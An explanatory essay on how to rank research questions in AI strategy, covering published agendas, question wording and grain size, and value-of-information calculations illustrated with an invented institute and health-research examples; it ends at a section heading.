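# How to rank research questions in AI strategy

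## What a ranking of research questions is for

*AI strategy careers*, from the course provider BlueDot Impact, describes AI strategy as figuring out what will happen with AI and what companies, nonprofits and governments should do about it at a high level. The field has far more open questions than researchers, so funders, institutes and researchers must choose which to study first. A ranking helps them choose by ordering the questions by how much a given amount of work on each would improve someone's decisions.

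### The field and its questions

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, orders AI governance work from foundational to applied. At the foundational end, strategy researchers look for high-level goals worth pursuing. Tactics researchers then look for plans that would reach those goals. The later stages are drafting policies, advocating for them and implementing them. Clarke lists largely the same organisations under strategy and tactics, and AI strategy in the broad sense covers both.

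Some questions matter to decisions in ways that aren't obvious at first. Clarke gives the example of how much computing power the human brain uses. The answer helps researchers estimate when AI powerful enough to transform society will arrive, and if it will arrive soon, slowly building up a large field of experts looks like a worse plan. Another question is whether progress around that time will be gradual or come in a jump. After a jump, only a few companies or governments would be likely to hold much power over the outcome, and most of the value of governance would lie in influencing them. *Which questions can't we punt* asks which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in government and the economy, and argues that people have to predict this and repair the weak points beforehand.

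Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale developments and choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Macrostrategy research* that the field has no single agreed name. Its examples of macrostrategy questions include how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space, and what a good future would consist of. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed, had a macrostrategy team. The team's page, *Macrostrategy Research Group*, lists existential risks (events that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy its prospects), population ethics and the impact of future technology. Macrostrategy is therefore wider than AI strategy, but the two now overlap a good deal, and 80,000 Hours finds it increasingly difficult to do serious macrostrategy without some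 attention to AI.

For ranking purposes, a research question is a question specific enough that one could say what would count as an answer. A research area is a group of related questions, such as "multi-agent security", the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact. People often rate areas because there are fewer of them, but a single rating averages over questions that may deserve different priorities. In law and AI, for example, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author would postpone most work on legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents, but they think work on rules for managing weaker systems could be worth doing now.

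### More questions than researchers

Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety, 500 of them in non-technical work. Those 500 include 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. The organisations that McAleese classes as "research" account for only about 160, although some in his "governance" class do research too. He based the figures on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that his estimates for past years kept going up and suggested that he might be undercounting by 50 to 100%. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on AI macrostrategy.

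A hundred or two hundred researchers are too few to answer all the pressing questions in AI strategy. *Which questions can't we punt* is meant to leave out whatever can wait, yet it has more than two dozen headings, most of which cover several questions. The first covers which capabilities AI developers will produce, on which technical basis, how fast, and what will drive or hold back progress. Each of these questions would take one person more than a year, and partial answers tend to raise further questions.

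A researcher could also spend three years on a question of little use without getting any clear sign of it. 80,000 Hours points out that the AI systems and political situations that macrostrategy deals with often do not exist yet, which makes it hard to check conclusions against reality.

Some people think that if nobody knows which questions matter, perhaps researchers should follow their curiosity rather than prioritise. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author accept that some research should work this way, but they want more of the field to start from the decisions people will soon face. Luke Muehlhauser took a middle position in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Because the field lacked strategic clarity, he advised people to give extra weight to what a project would teach them about themselves and to the skills and career prospects it would bring. That seems reasonable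 for one person choosing a project, but it helps a funder less, because every grant puts one question ahead of another even if the funder has no written ranking.

### Why a list of risks will not do

A ranking of risks can look like a ranking of questions. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which the experts judged the likelihood and severity of 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organisations carry on as they are. Catastrophic outcomes include harms on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 stay at 10% or above.

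This is useful for deciding where to take care but is a poor guide to what to study. The gap between the two scenarios suggests why. The experts expected worthwhile efforts to bring a large improvement. To the extent that people already know what those efforts are, the improvement depends on someone making them, and more research would add little.

A severe risk may in fact contain no question whose answer would change what anyone does. People may know the right response and lack the money or the will to carry it out, or the same response may be best whatever the answer turns out to be. Imagine that security engineers agree on how an AI company should guard the files that contain its most advanced model, and that the company has not paid for the work. The risk of theft could be very high. A new study of exactly how high would leave the engineers with the same list of things to install. (If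 the company is holding back because its board doubts the danger, then there is a question worth studying after all, namely what evidence would persuade the board.)

Even when a risk contains useful questions, its rank doesn't show which ones they are. "Competitive dynamics", for example, was among the five risks with the highest expected severity. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls it an instrumental risk, one that creates other risks, because companies and countries in a race have reason to neglect safety. A researcher who accepts this could study whether rivals can check on one another's work or how far ahead the leader is, and one answer might be much more useful than the other. Some questions also belong to no particular risk. The question of how fast AI will progress matters for nearly every risk people worry about, so it has no natural place in a list of risks.

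Rankings of careers and of funding proposals differ from rankings of questions for more practical reasons. 80,000 Hours publishes a list of the career paths it thinks have the highest impact, and much of its review of macrostrategy is about whether a person would enjoy abstract work with little feedback and whether anyone is hiring. These considerations matter to someone choosing a career, but they have little to do with which question that person should work on first.

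A funding proposal joins a question to a team, a method and a budget, so a funder may be right to back a strong team that proposes a middling question. Clarke, following the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, describes two ways research can do good. People can use the finished product to make better decisions, or the work can build the expertise and connections of those who do it. A ranking of questions covers only the first. But it can help a funder see what is missing from a pile of proposals. If a question near the top has attracted no good proposal, the funder has a reason to commission one.

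### Different users, different rankings

Funders mostly want to know what more money would buy, which is not the same as what is most important. The project behind *AI Security Priorities* (2026) used the judgements of more than 20 experts to produce separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. An area can be vital and yet so expensive that a small grant would achieve nothing in it. For this reason, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists what $10 million over two years would achieve in each area, and gave separate advice to funders with more money and longer horizons.

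An institute's main resource is its staff. If it employs four economists and nobody who understands computer hardware, a question about chips will rank lower there than for the field as a whole. But an institute can usually move a researcher to a new question more easily than a funder can take back a grant, so it can risk starting on something uncertain and reassess after a few months.

For individual researchers, the personal considerations that Muehlhauser lists also matter, as does the scope of the question. Clarke thinks that junior researchers in particular often do better with narrow questions, because they are more likely to make progress on them. For example, he suggests asking how the performance of large language models changes with their size, rather than asking about every kind of deep-learning model. Some published lists are already tailored to individuals. *AI governance and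 strategy*, by Barnard and Robertson, concentrates on the questions that seem most important to Barnard.

Governments have deadlines that other users lack. An official drafting a law for the coming year needs answers before the draft is final, and a better answer two years later may be of little use to her. Governments also care about particular kinds of harm. In a survey reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72% of current and former national-security officials and other professionals in the field put adversarial misuse of AI, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. The experts in the MIT and Queensland study also rated weapons and cyberattacks as severe, but their top five included concentrated power and false information. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since IST asked about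 threats to US national security. That is itself a reason to expect a defence ministry and a charitable foundation to want different rankings.

Anyone who ranks research questions has to state whose decision the ranking serves, over what period, and with what resources, because the order means little without this information. A question that needs a laboratory and five years of work may belong at the top of a government science agency's ranking and at the bottom of a doctoral student's.

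### What goes into a ranking

Four considerations come up again and again when people rank questions.

- **Importance** is how much better things would go if someone answered the question and people used the answer. An excellent answer that reaches nobody who could act on it scores low.
- **Tractability** is how much progress a stated amount of extra work would bring. The amount has to be part of the estimate, because one person working for a year and a team of 20 working for five may face quite different prospects on the same question.
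- **Neglectedness** is how little work the question already receives. The usual thought is that the first few people to study something will find more than the next few.
- **Timeliness** is whether decision-makers need an answer before other researchers, or later AI systems, would supply it anyway. *Which questions can't we punt* rests on this consideration, and its three authors do not accept that an area's importance and past neglect are enough by themselves to justify work on it now.

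Ranking research questions follows roughly this order. The people doing the ranking first collect the candidate questions and make them specific. They then estimate how important each one is, by asking either which decisions an answer could change or how much it would change a forecast. Next they estimate tractability and neglectedness, and judge which questions can wait. It makes sense to combine the judgements only after these steps. The judgements may come from a few experts or, for very long lists, from language models. The ranking needs revising as new studies appear and as AI changes. Finally, someone ought to test whether the ranking led to better questions than people would have chosen without it.

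### An invented example

An imaginary institute has one researcher-year to spend, meaning one person's full-time work for a year. Its director is considering two questions.

- **Question A:** will AI progress over the next three years be fast or slow?
- **Question B:** can outside inspectors verify what a large training run is doing?

A training run is the process in which a developer's computers adjust a new model using enormous amounts of data. It often takes weeks or months.

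Question A is too vague as it stands. The institute would have to pick a measure of what AI systems can do and a rate of improvement that separates fast from slow. The answer would then be a probability, backed by enough evidence for other people to rely on it. Many plans depend on that probability, including the institute's choice between training junior staff, who will be most useful in several years, and hiring experienced people now.

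An answer to B could be a method of inspection, with evidence on how easily a developer could fool it, or good grounds for thinking that no such method can work. The main users would be governments considering an agreement to limit certain kinds of training, since a government may refuse to sign if it cannot tell whether the others are complying. Clarke's overview includes a real project on a related question, how AI developers could make claims about their own work easier for others to check. He classifies that project as tactics and work on the speed of AI progress, the subject of A, as strategy.

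The director has to choose which of the two questions one researcher will work on for a year, and cannot split the researcher's time between them. Question A bears on many plans and question B on one kind of agreement, and the director has no obvious unit for comparing them.

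## Assembling the list of questions

The director of the invented institute started with only two questions. Most real rankings start with dozens or hundreds, and someone has to collect, sort and reword them before anyone can judge them. Leaving a question out at this stage matters a good deal, because raters can't pick it later.

### Where candidates come from

Several organisations have published research agendas, which are the quickest source of questions. Searching the research literature takes longer, but it also shows which questions already have answers. Authors often end a paper with questions they could not settle, which tend to be more specific than those in agendas.

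Interviews bring in people who make decisions but don't write papers. An interviewer can ask an official which choices she expects to face in the next two years and what she would like to know first. Requests for advice are another clue to what decision-makers need. GovAI, an AI governance institute, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that AI companies and government bodies sent it a growing number of requests for expert input. An institute can log such requests to build a list of questions that somebody wanted answered.

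Groups can also use workshops to gather questions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes a workshop on the security of generative AI in *Academic engagement*. The discussions there informed a "problem book" of research problems, which informed the institute's list of priority research areas.

Calls for submissions reach people the organisers have never heard of. A funder's agenda can also work as a call for submissions. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences lists the questions it wants to fund this year but also welcomes proposals on other questions that serve the same scientific aim.

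Whatever the source, it helps to record each question's original wording, its date, who proposed it and who might use the answer, because the people sorting the list will need all four.

### What the published lists do and do not rank

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an influential list of 11 questions. They covered AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), AI strategy, and how quickly AI would transform the world once it became powerful enough. He chose questions he thought were important and actionable, but did not rank them. For each one he explained what people might do differently if they had an answer. For example, if alignment turned out to be very hard, funders could put money into persuading people of this and into international coordination. If not, they could help the companies or countries most likely to use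 AI wisely. He also gave an example of how to start on each question and said who was already working on it. His estimate that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions is out of date, but his format is still worth copying.

Barnard and Robertson grouped their questions by theme, with a few under most themes, and did not rank them either. They preferred clarity to completeness. They acknowledged that neither of them had ever held a job in AI governance, and they told readers to be very cautious about their questions on the EU.

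The largest joint effort is the Singapore Consensus, which covers technical research on AI safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by combining proposals from an international scientific report and other agendas. They sent the draft to a steering committee and all the participants in a conference, more than 100 people from 13 countries, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The document lists the most urgent directions within areas such as cyber misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't score them. Because the aim was to record broad agreement, questions that divide experts were less likely to be included, and some of those may be the most useful to study. The document also excludes policy research, but a person ranking questions in AI strategy can still find a few candidates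 in it, such as how special hardware could let companies or states prove that they are keeping their commitments, which is close to the director's question B.

The closest of these lists to a ranking is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Barnett and Scher (2025) catalogued about 400 questions and starred those they thought especially important. The starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the list, so a funder who relied only on the stars would still have around 160 candidates. The other labels may be more useful for sorting. They mark questions that are too vague to be projects, questions that suit people inside the US government or AI companies, and questions that nobody can make much progress on yet.

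Barnett and Scher also show which of their top questions matter in each of four scenarios: a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, a US government project to build advanced AI, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They give the halt the most attention because they think it is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Readers who disagree with that judgment have much less reason to trust the stars they give to questions, though the list itself is still useful.

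UK AISI instead gives its criteria, in *Our Research Agenda*. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the agenda to May 2025, three months after the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security. The institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and whose solutions suit a government-backed organisation. These criteria lead to six areas, including cyber misuse, criminal misuse and AI systems that escape human control. The agenda numbers the areas but doesn't call the numbers a ranking. The institute also keeps part of its work secret, so a topic's absence from the agenda is weak evidence that the institute thinks it unimportant.

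Other organisations publish their past work, and an outsider has to infer their questions from it. GovAI's job advertisement *Research Fellow* mentions that the institute published its first research agenda in 2018. GovAI's latest annual report groups the year's research into six workstreams, including risk management, the economics of AI and the governance of AI agents. Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for superintelligent AI, lists its work so far, such as models of how fast AI could speed up its own progress. Past work depends on who was available and what they were good at, as well as on what seemed important.

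The number of lists a question appears on is an unreliable basis for ranking it, because the lists borrow from one another and a question on five of them may come from one person. The first version of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on agendas from UK AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Barnard and Robertson also often drew on other people's lists. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* includes some open questions copied word for word from earlier works and others produced with the help of language models.

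### Large exercises in conservation science

Conservation scientists have gathered questions on a much larger scale. For *The identification of 100 ecological questions of high policy relevance in the UK*, William Sutherland and colleagues (2006) brought together representatives of 28 organisations involved in policy and scientists from 10 academic institutions. The participants consulted at least 654 policy-makers and academics and collected 1,003 questions. At a two-day workshop, they cut the list to 100, keeping the questions the policy organisations preferred.

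A second exercise, *One Hundred Questions of Importance to the Conservation of Global Biological Diversity* (Sutherland et al., 2009), covered the whole world and started with 2,291 questions from 761 people. The organisers' representatives voted by email to shorten the list, then met for two days to agree on the final 100. The email vote seems a sensible addition, since a group discussing even 1,003 questions one by one over two eight-hour days would have less than a minute for each.

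Both published lists group the 100 questions by theme, so the exercises produced shortlists rather than rankings. The British rule about who decides may be the most useful part to copy for AI strategy. Researchers could propose questions, and the people who would use the answers could choose among them. The scale would be harder to match, because the British exercise consulted more people than the 500 McAleese counted in non-technical AI safety work. An exercise of that size in AI strategy would need many people from outside the field.

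The British organisers also noticed that policy-makers preferred broad questions, while scientists are often best at answering specific ones. Someone therefore had to break the broad questions into specific ones before research could begin.

### Merging, rewording and screening

Two entries are duplicates if one answer would settle both. Similar wording is a poor test. Barnard and Robertson ask how likely an AI arms race between the US and China is, and Barnett and Scher ask what could reduce racing between nations. Both concern racing, but the first needs a forecast and the second needs a list of measures with evidence that they work, so they should stay separate. Sorting a few hundred questions by hand is tedious but possible. For thousands, a language model can group similar ones first.

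The next job is to reword vague questions. Barnett and Scher ask how viable compute governance is, meaning attempts to control AI by controlling the specialised chips that developers need. Nobody could say when a researcher had finished answering that. Suggestions from Barnard and Robertson can be adapted into three questions with clearer endings:

1. By how many months did US export controls on advanced chips set back the leading Chinese AI developers by the end of 2025?
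2. If China stopped exporting the raw materials for chips that it largely controls, how long would chipmakers in the US and allied countries take to replace each one?
3. By what percentage does the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance fall each year?

The first answer would be a number of months with a range around it, the second a length of time for each material, and the third a yearly rate. If that rate is high, denying chips to a rival delays it less. The three answers together still don't cover the original question, because a researcher could have all of them without learning whether governments would keep controls in place for a decade. The vague question is therefore worth keeping as a heading, as a reminder of what is missing.

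A narrow question can still be useful to someone making a large decision. Researchers at GovAI wanted to know why American firms were building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. They estimated that building and running a 100-megawatt data centre would cost a similar amount there and in the US. They call the estimates provisional because there is little public data. If the estimates are roughly right, something other than an inherent cost advantage is drawing firms to the Emirates.

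One way to check a question's wording is to write down a first result that someone could produce within a few months. If nobody can think of one, the question probably needs more work. *Eighteen Open Research Questions for Governing Advanced AI* pairs each question with a near-term research goal of this kind.

Screening then removes questions that are outside the ranking's scope, that someone has already answered, or that events have made obsolete. For example, Barnard and Robertson asked about the Department of Homeland Security's role under an executive order on AI that President Biden issued and President Trump later revoked. Part of their question is still relevant, because the department's competence could still matter, but someone would have to rewrite it.

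The person screening the list should not drop questions because they seem unimportant, since that would mean ranking them alone, before the raters have seen them. Briefly noting the reason for each deletion lets a colleague disagree.

### Questions that need disentangling first

Some questions are hard to reword because nobody has yet worked out what they consist of. In 2017 a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute used the term "disentanglement" for research that turns such problems into questions other people can work on, and argued that AI strategy needed it more than anything else. The field's central questions, such as how arms races might develop and whether one actor or many would control advanced AI, were tangled up with one another and fitted no existing discipline. Few people seemed to be good at separating them. Economists, lawyers and specialists on China could start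 once the questions had been separated, and most concrete policy work had to wait until the strategic questions were better understood.

One example was which paths AI development could take and how the right policies would differ between them. A good set of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in two of them and does harm in a third. Without one, people argue about the policy while imagining different futures.

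Readers objected that if AI strategists wait to make recommendations, governments will listen to somebody else, and that early proposals attract criticism that improves later ones. The post now carries a note that its author no longer endorses it, but its description of the field is still partly accurate. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that many of their questions were still one or two steps away from being well-scoped projects. They describe four scenarios and note which questions matter in each, in an attempt at the kind of map that the field lacked in 2017.

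Karnofsky, by contrast, saw much value in attacking a big question directly, even if the answer was rough. His example was a report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI systems with biological brains. The report dealt with many sub-questions briefly or badly, and other researchers then wrote reports on those, so the first attempt at an answer did much to separate the big question into smaller ones. This approach seems right for questions where a rough answer is possible, but it is less helpful where people don't agree on what would count as an answer.

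Ranking tangled questions too early causes two problems. First, raters may be judging different things. When asked about a "fast takeoff", one expert may think of how quickly AI systems improve and another of whether governments will have time to react, so the average of their ratings applies to neither question. Second, experts tend to rate a tangled question as important but intractable, because they can't picture where to begin. A formula that multiplies the two ratings may then put it low on the list, along with any excellent questions it contains.

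A practical remedy is to list the disentangling as a separate project. For example, a person can finish "Define three versions of fast takeoff and say which decisions depend on each" in a few months, and raters can compare it with other projects of that size. The resulting questions then go onto the list for raters to judge afresh.

### How grain size changes a ranking

Grain size is how much a single entry on the list covers. Changing it can move an area from the top of a ranking to the bottom, or make it more likely to rank first, even if nobody changes their mind about the area.

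Suppose experts divide 100 points among ten research areas. Verifying AI agreements ranks first with 20 points, and the other nine areas get just under nine each. Now suppose the organisers had split verification into five questions and left the other areas whole. If the experts still gave verification 20 points in total, each question would get four, and all five would rank below every other area.

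If the experts instead rate every entry separately from one to five, splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose all ten areas are equally good and the average ratings differ only by chance. Before the split, verification has a one in ten chance of coming first. After it, verification has five of the 14 entries, so if the errors in their ratings are independent, the chance that one of the five comes first is 5/14, or about 36%. The best-rated of the five will also look better than it is, by about 0.6 points on average if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point.

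Published lists vary in their level of detail for reasons that have little to do with importance. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, written for a fund that supports alignment research, describes some fields in much more detail than others. The institute warns that this isn't a sign of importance, because much of the difference comes from what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far. The sections are ordered roughly from theoretical to empirical, not by priority. In a separate announcement, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Anyone who takes questions from that list and then adds points for neglectedness could therefore count neglectedness twice.

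It sometimes makes sense to split an area into separate questions. To estimate how likely a Chinese company was to build AI that caused a catastrophe, Barnard and Robertson asked whether a Chinese company would build transformative AI before an American one, what safety measures it would take, and how quickly it could catch up if an American company got there first. These questions need different specialists, so separate entries make sense. But the value of answering one can depend on the answers to the others. If Chinese companies are very unlikely to build transformative AI, first or later, their safety measures matter less, and a rater who considers the safety question alone may overrate it.

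The simplest way to limit these effects is to choose a standard size, such as a year's work for one person, and split or merge entries until most are roughly that size. Another way is to rank the areas first and then the questions within each area. Whoever publishes the result should also report how many entries each area had, so that readers can tell whether five places in the top ten reflect five separate discoveries or one area split into five.

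### Looking for missing questions

By this point the list still contains only what somebody thought to propose. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author end *Which questions can't we punt* with the prompts they used to find the questions that can't wait. In slightly different words, they are:

- Which decisions might people soon get wrong because they are confused?
- Imagine that AI has been improving explosively for a year and things have gone badly wrong. What do you wish you had understood earlier?
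- Interview yourself as if you were the user of the research. What do you keep running into and wanting to understand better?
- What do people whose judgement you trust strongly disagree about, or get wrong?
- Imagine that sensible adults are in charge. What have they worked out, and what are they not bothering with?

The authors offer these prompts as inspiration and don't claim to have tested them. The second asks people to describe a particular failure, which usually brings up more questions than asking them what is important. In the invented example, the director might imagine that governments signed an agreement to limit training and that one of them cheated for months before anyone noticed. She would then wish she had known how long cheating could go undetected, which is more specific than question B. The last prompt can also shorten a list, since it asks what people could safely ignore.

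Good questions are easier to find after writing down some bad ones. One reader of the 2017 argument about disentanglement recommended setting a timer for seven minutes and listing as many questions as possible without judging them. The fourth prompt probably works best with people from outside one's own circle. Most of the lists above come from organisations that worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and their staff read one another's work. A labour economist or an official who buys software for a health service may ask something that none of them has thought of.

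## Importance as the power to change decisions

The director of the invented institute still has no common unit for comparing questions A and B. Decision analysis, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, offers one. It measures the importance of a question by how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before choosing. This is the value of information. (Some researchers use the same term for an expected change in a forecast, which is a different quantity.)

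### A perfect answer to question A

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the plans that depend on question A come down to one choice between preparing now for fast AI progress and waiting. The director thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will be fast. The payoffs below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Fast progress (40%) | Slow progress (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
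| Prepare now | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Wait | 10 | 70 | 46 |
| Choose after learning the answer | 100 | 70 | 82 |

The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For preparing, it is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. For waiting, it is 46, so preparing is better on present knowledge. Someone who learned the answer first would prepare if progress would be fast and wait if it would be slow, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82. This is 30 more than the expected payoff of preparing without knowing the answer.

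That 30 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In words, it is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected payoff of the best choice on present knowledge. In symbols, slightly simplified from Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*:

EVPI = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

Here d is an option, θ is everything the decision-maker doesn't know, and U(d, θ) is the payoff. E means the probability-weighted average, and max means the value of the best option. The two terms differ only in the order of E and max, so the decision-maker chooses after learning θ in the first term and before learning it in the second.

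A shortcut gives the same number. Preparing is a mistake only if progress is slow, which has a 60% chance, and the mistake loses 70 − 20 = 50, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30. If the director were 90% sure of fast progress, the chance of a mistake would be 10%, and perfect information would be worth 5. Perfect information is worth the most, about 32, when the chance of fast progress is about 36%, because preparing and waiting then look equally good.

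No study of question A can be worth more than 30 to this decision. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) advises analysts to compare this ceiling with the cost of research and stop there if the research would cost more.

### One unknown among several

Most decisions depend on several unknowns, and a study usually addresses only one or two of them. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one unknown for certain while the others stay uncertain. In words, it is the expected payoff of choosing after learning that one thing, minus the expected payoff of the best choice on present knowledge. If φ is the unknown in question, then:

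EVPPI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | φ]] − max E[U(d, θ)]

The vertical bar means "given". The inner average covers the unknowns that remain once φ is known.

Suppose the payoffs of preparing also depend on whether governments want outside advice. They are 20 higher than the table shows if governments do and 20 lower if they don't, and both cases are equally likely whatever the speed of progress. Someone who learned only that governments wanted advice would prepare, for an expected payoff of 72. Someone who learned only that they didn't would wait, for an expected 46, because preparing would be worth 32. The average of 72 and 46 is 59, so this second question is worth the difference between 59 and the 52 expected from preparing without an answer, which is 7.

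Learning the speed of progress is still worth 30, and learning the second answer as well adds nothing. Once people know how fast progress will be, governments' appetite for advice no longer changes what they should do. The separate values of 30 and 7 therefore can't be added, and a ranking that lists both questions should note that the second loses all its value if someone answers the first. For this reason, Fenwick and colleagues recommend valuing unknowns as a group when one study would inform several of them.

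### A study that may be wrong

Real studies leave doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular study with a particular chance of misleading people. In words, it is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the study's result, minus the expected payoff of the best choice on present knowledge. If X is the result:

EVSI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | X]] − max E[U(d, θ)]

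Imagine a one-year study of question A that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether progress is going to be fast or slow. There are four possible outcomes:

- Progress is fast and the study says so (32%). People prepare and get 100.
- Progress is slow but the study says fast (12%). They prepare and get 20.
- Progress is fast but the study says slow (8%). They wait and get 10.
- Progress is slow and the study says so (48%). They wait and get 70.

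The expected payoff is 32 + 2.4 + 0.8 + 33.6 = 68.8, so the study is worth 16.8. That is slightly more than half the value of a perfect answer, even though the study is right 80% of the time. A report of slow progress would lower the chance of fast progress from 40% to 14%, low enough to make waiting the better choice. If the study were right only 54% of the time, neither result would change the probability enough to change the choice, so the study would be worth nothing.

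The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) takes off the cost. In words, it is the value of the study to everyone whose decision it would improve, minus what the study costs. If the EVSI is a value per person and n people stand to benefit:

ENBS = n × EVSI − cost

Analysts usually give less weight to benefits that come later. In the invented example, the payoffs already cover everybody affected, so n is 1.

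A comparable one-researcher-year study of question B is worth 30 in the same units, 13.2 more than the study of A. Since both take the same effort, B ranks higher. Even a perfect answer to A would be worth only as much as the study of B. These figures assume both studies produce a result; the chance that a study fails altogether is part of tractability.

### Large stakes and no value

The stakes are far larger than before if the payoff from preparing is 1,000 when progress is fast and 900 when it is slow, compared with 100 and 50 from waiting. But preparing is better in both cases, so learning the answer would not change anyone's decision. The expected payoff is 940 with or without the information, so answering the question is worth zero.

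Ranking questions by the severity of a risk goes wrong for this reason. Ranking them by uncertainty also goes wrong, because a quantity can be extremely uncertain without affecting what anyone should do.

### How health research uses the method

Health systems must decide which treatments to pay for and which trials to fund, and value of information has been tested in practice more in health care than in most fields. The reports by Fenwick and colleagues and Rothery and colleagues come from a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics. The procedure starts with a model that predicts the benefits and costs of each treatment. Analysts give every uncertain quantity a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Leaving out a quantity because little is known about it would amount to assuming that its value is certain. A computer then draws a value for every quantity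 and calculates how well each treatment does, repeating this perhaps 10,000 times.

Fenwick and colleagues show the calculation with five draws and three treatments. The treatment that is best on average gives 13 units of health per patient, where a unit is a year of life in full health. Choosing the best treatment separately in each draw gives an average of 15, so perfect information is worth two units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with later benefits discounted, the total is 943 units. If each unit is worth $50,000, research could be worth up to about $47 million.

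That result depends a good deal on the five years. Fenwick and colleagues note that published analyses tend to use one year and then 10 to 20 years, without clear justification.

If the ceiling exceeds the cost of research, the analysts next ask which unknowns are worth studying, and then which study design has the highest net benefit. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* reports a recent example, for a follow-up to a trial of penicillin allergy testing. The choice of what to measure mattered far more than the number of participants. A trial that measured only clinical outcomes would be worth £249 per patient, and adding data on costs and quality of life would raise this to £3,097. The best size was 840 participants, with a net benefit of £241.7 million. A trial of 1,267 would cost about £500,000 more and have a slightly lower net benefit.

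Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried the method on real choices at SWOG, a large American cancer trials network. Between February 2015 and December 2016, they valued nine proposed trials for the committee that decides which proposals to send on for funding. The values ranged from minus $2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. Members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, first without the values and then with them.

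Eight of the nine average scores changed. A bladder-cancer trial worth $2.4 billion rose from joint fifth place to joint first. But the most valuable proposal, for cancers whose original site is unknown, started with the worst score, and its score didn't change. The committee didn't reverse any of its recommendations to approve or reject. Carlson and colleagues report that the rankings before and after were significantly different (P = 0.03). Seven of the nine scores got worse, though, so their test may mostly have detected a general loss of enthusiasm. No other committee scored the proposals twice without seeing the values, so some of the change could also have come from scoring them a second time.

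By the formulas above, a study can't be worth less than zero before its costs are subtracted, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result. The negative values at SWOG came mainly from the price of new drugs. Even when a year of healthy life was valued at $150,000, the benefit to patients was often worth less than the cost of treating them. Doctors would presumably prescribe an effective drug anyway, so a favorable trial result could add more to treatment costs than the health benefit was worth. Some researchers complained that they had no control over drug prices. Carlson and colleagues then calculated a second set of values without treatment costs, and all nine were positive.

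A full analysis takes a lot of time. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) estimated in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* that each topic in a British pilot took about six weeks of a researcher's time, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. At that rate, valuing 100 questions would take one person more than 11 years. According to Carlson and colleagues, British committees found such results interesting and potentially useful but did not change their decisions because of them. *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*, a commentary on the ISPOR reports, noted that research funders still don't routinely use quantitative methods of this kind. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study in that specialty that had valued a particular research design.

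Simpler methods may be enough for ranking. *The Role of Value-of-Information Analysis in a Health Care Research Priority Setting* (Corro Ramos, Rutten-van Mölken and Al, 2013) used a hypothetical model with three groups of unknowns to compare the EVPPI with sensitivity analyses, in which analysts vary some inputs and see how much the result changes. In most cases all the methods ranked the unknowns in the same order, and they disagreed only when the scores were close. The full EVPPI calculation was still necessary to estimate the value of further research. This is encouraging for people who have no model, but it comes from a single invented case in which every unknown affected the same decision. It is weaker evidence about comparing questions like A and B, which affect different decisions.

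### Does it work for AI strategy?

A health analyst usually has a short list of treatments, an accepted unit of benefit and a payer who will make the decision. People working on AI strategy often have none of these, and five objections follow from that.

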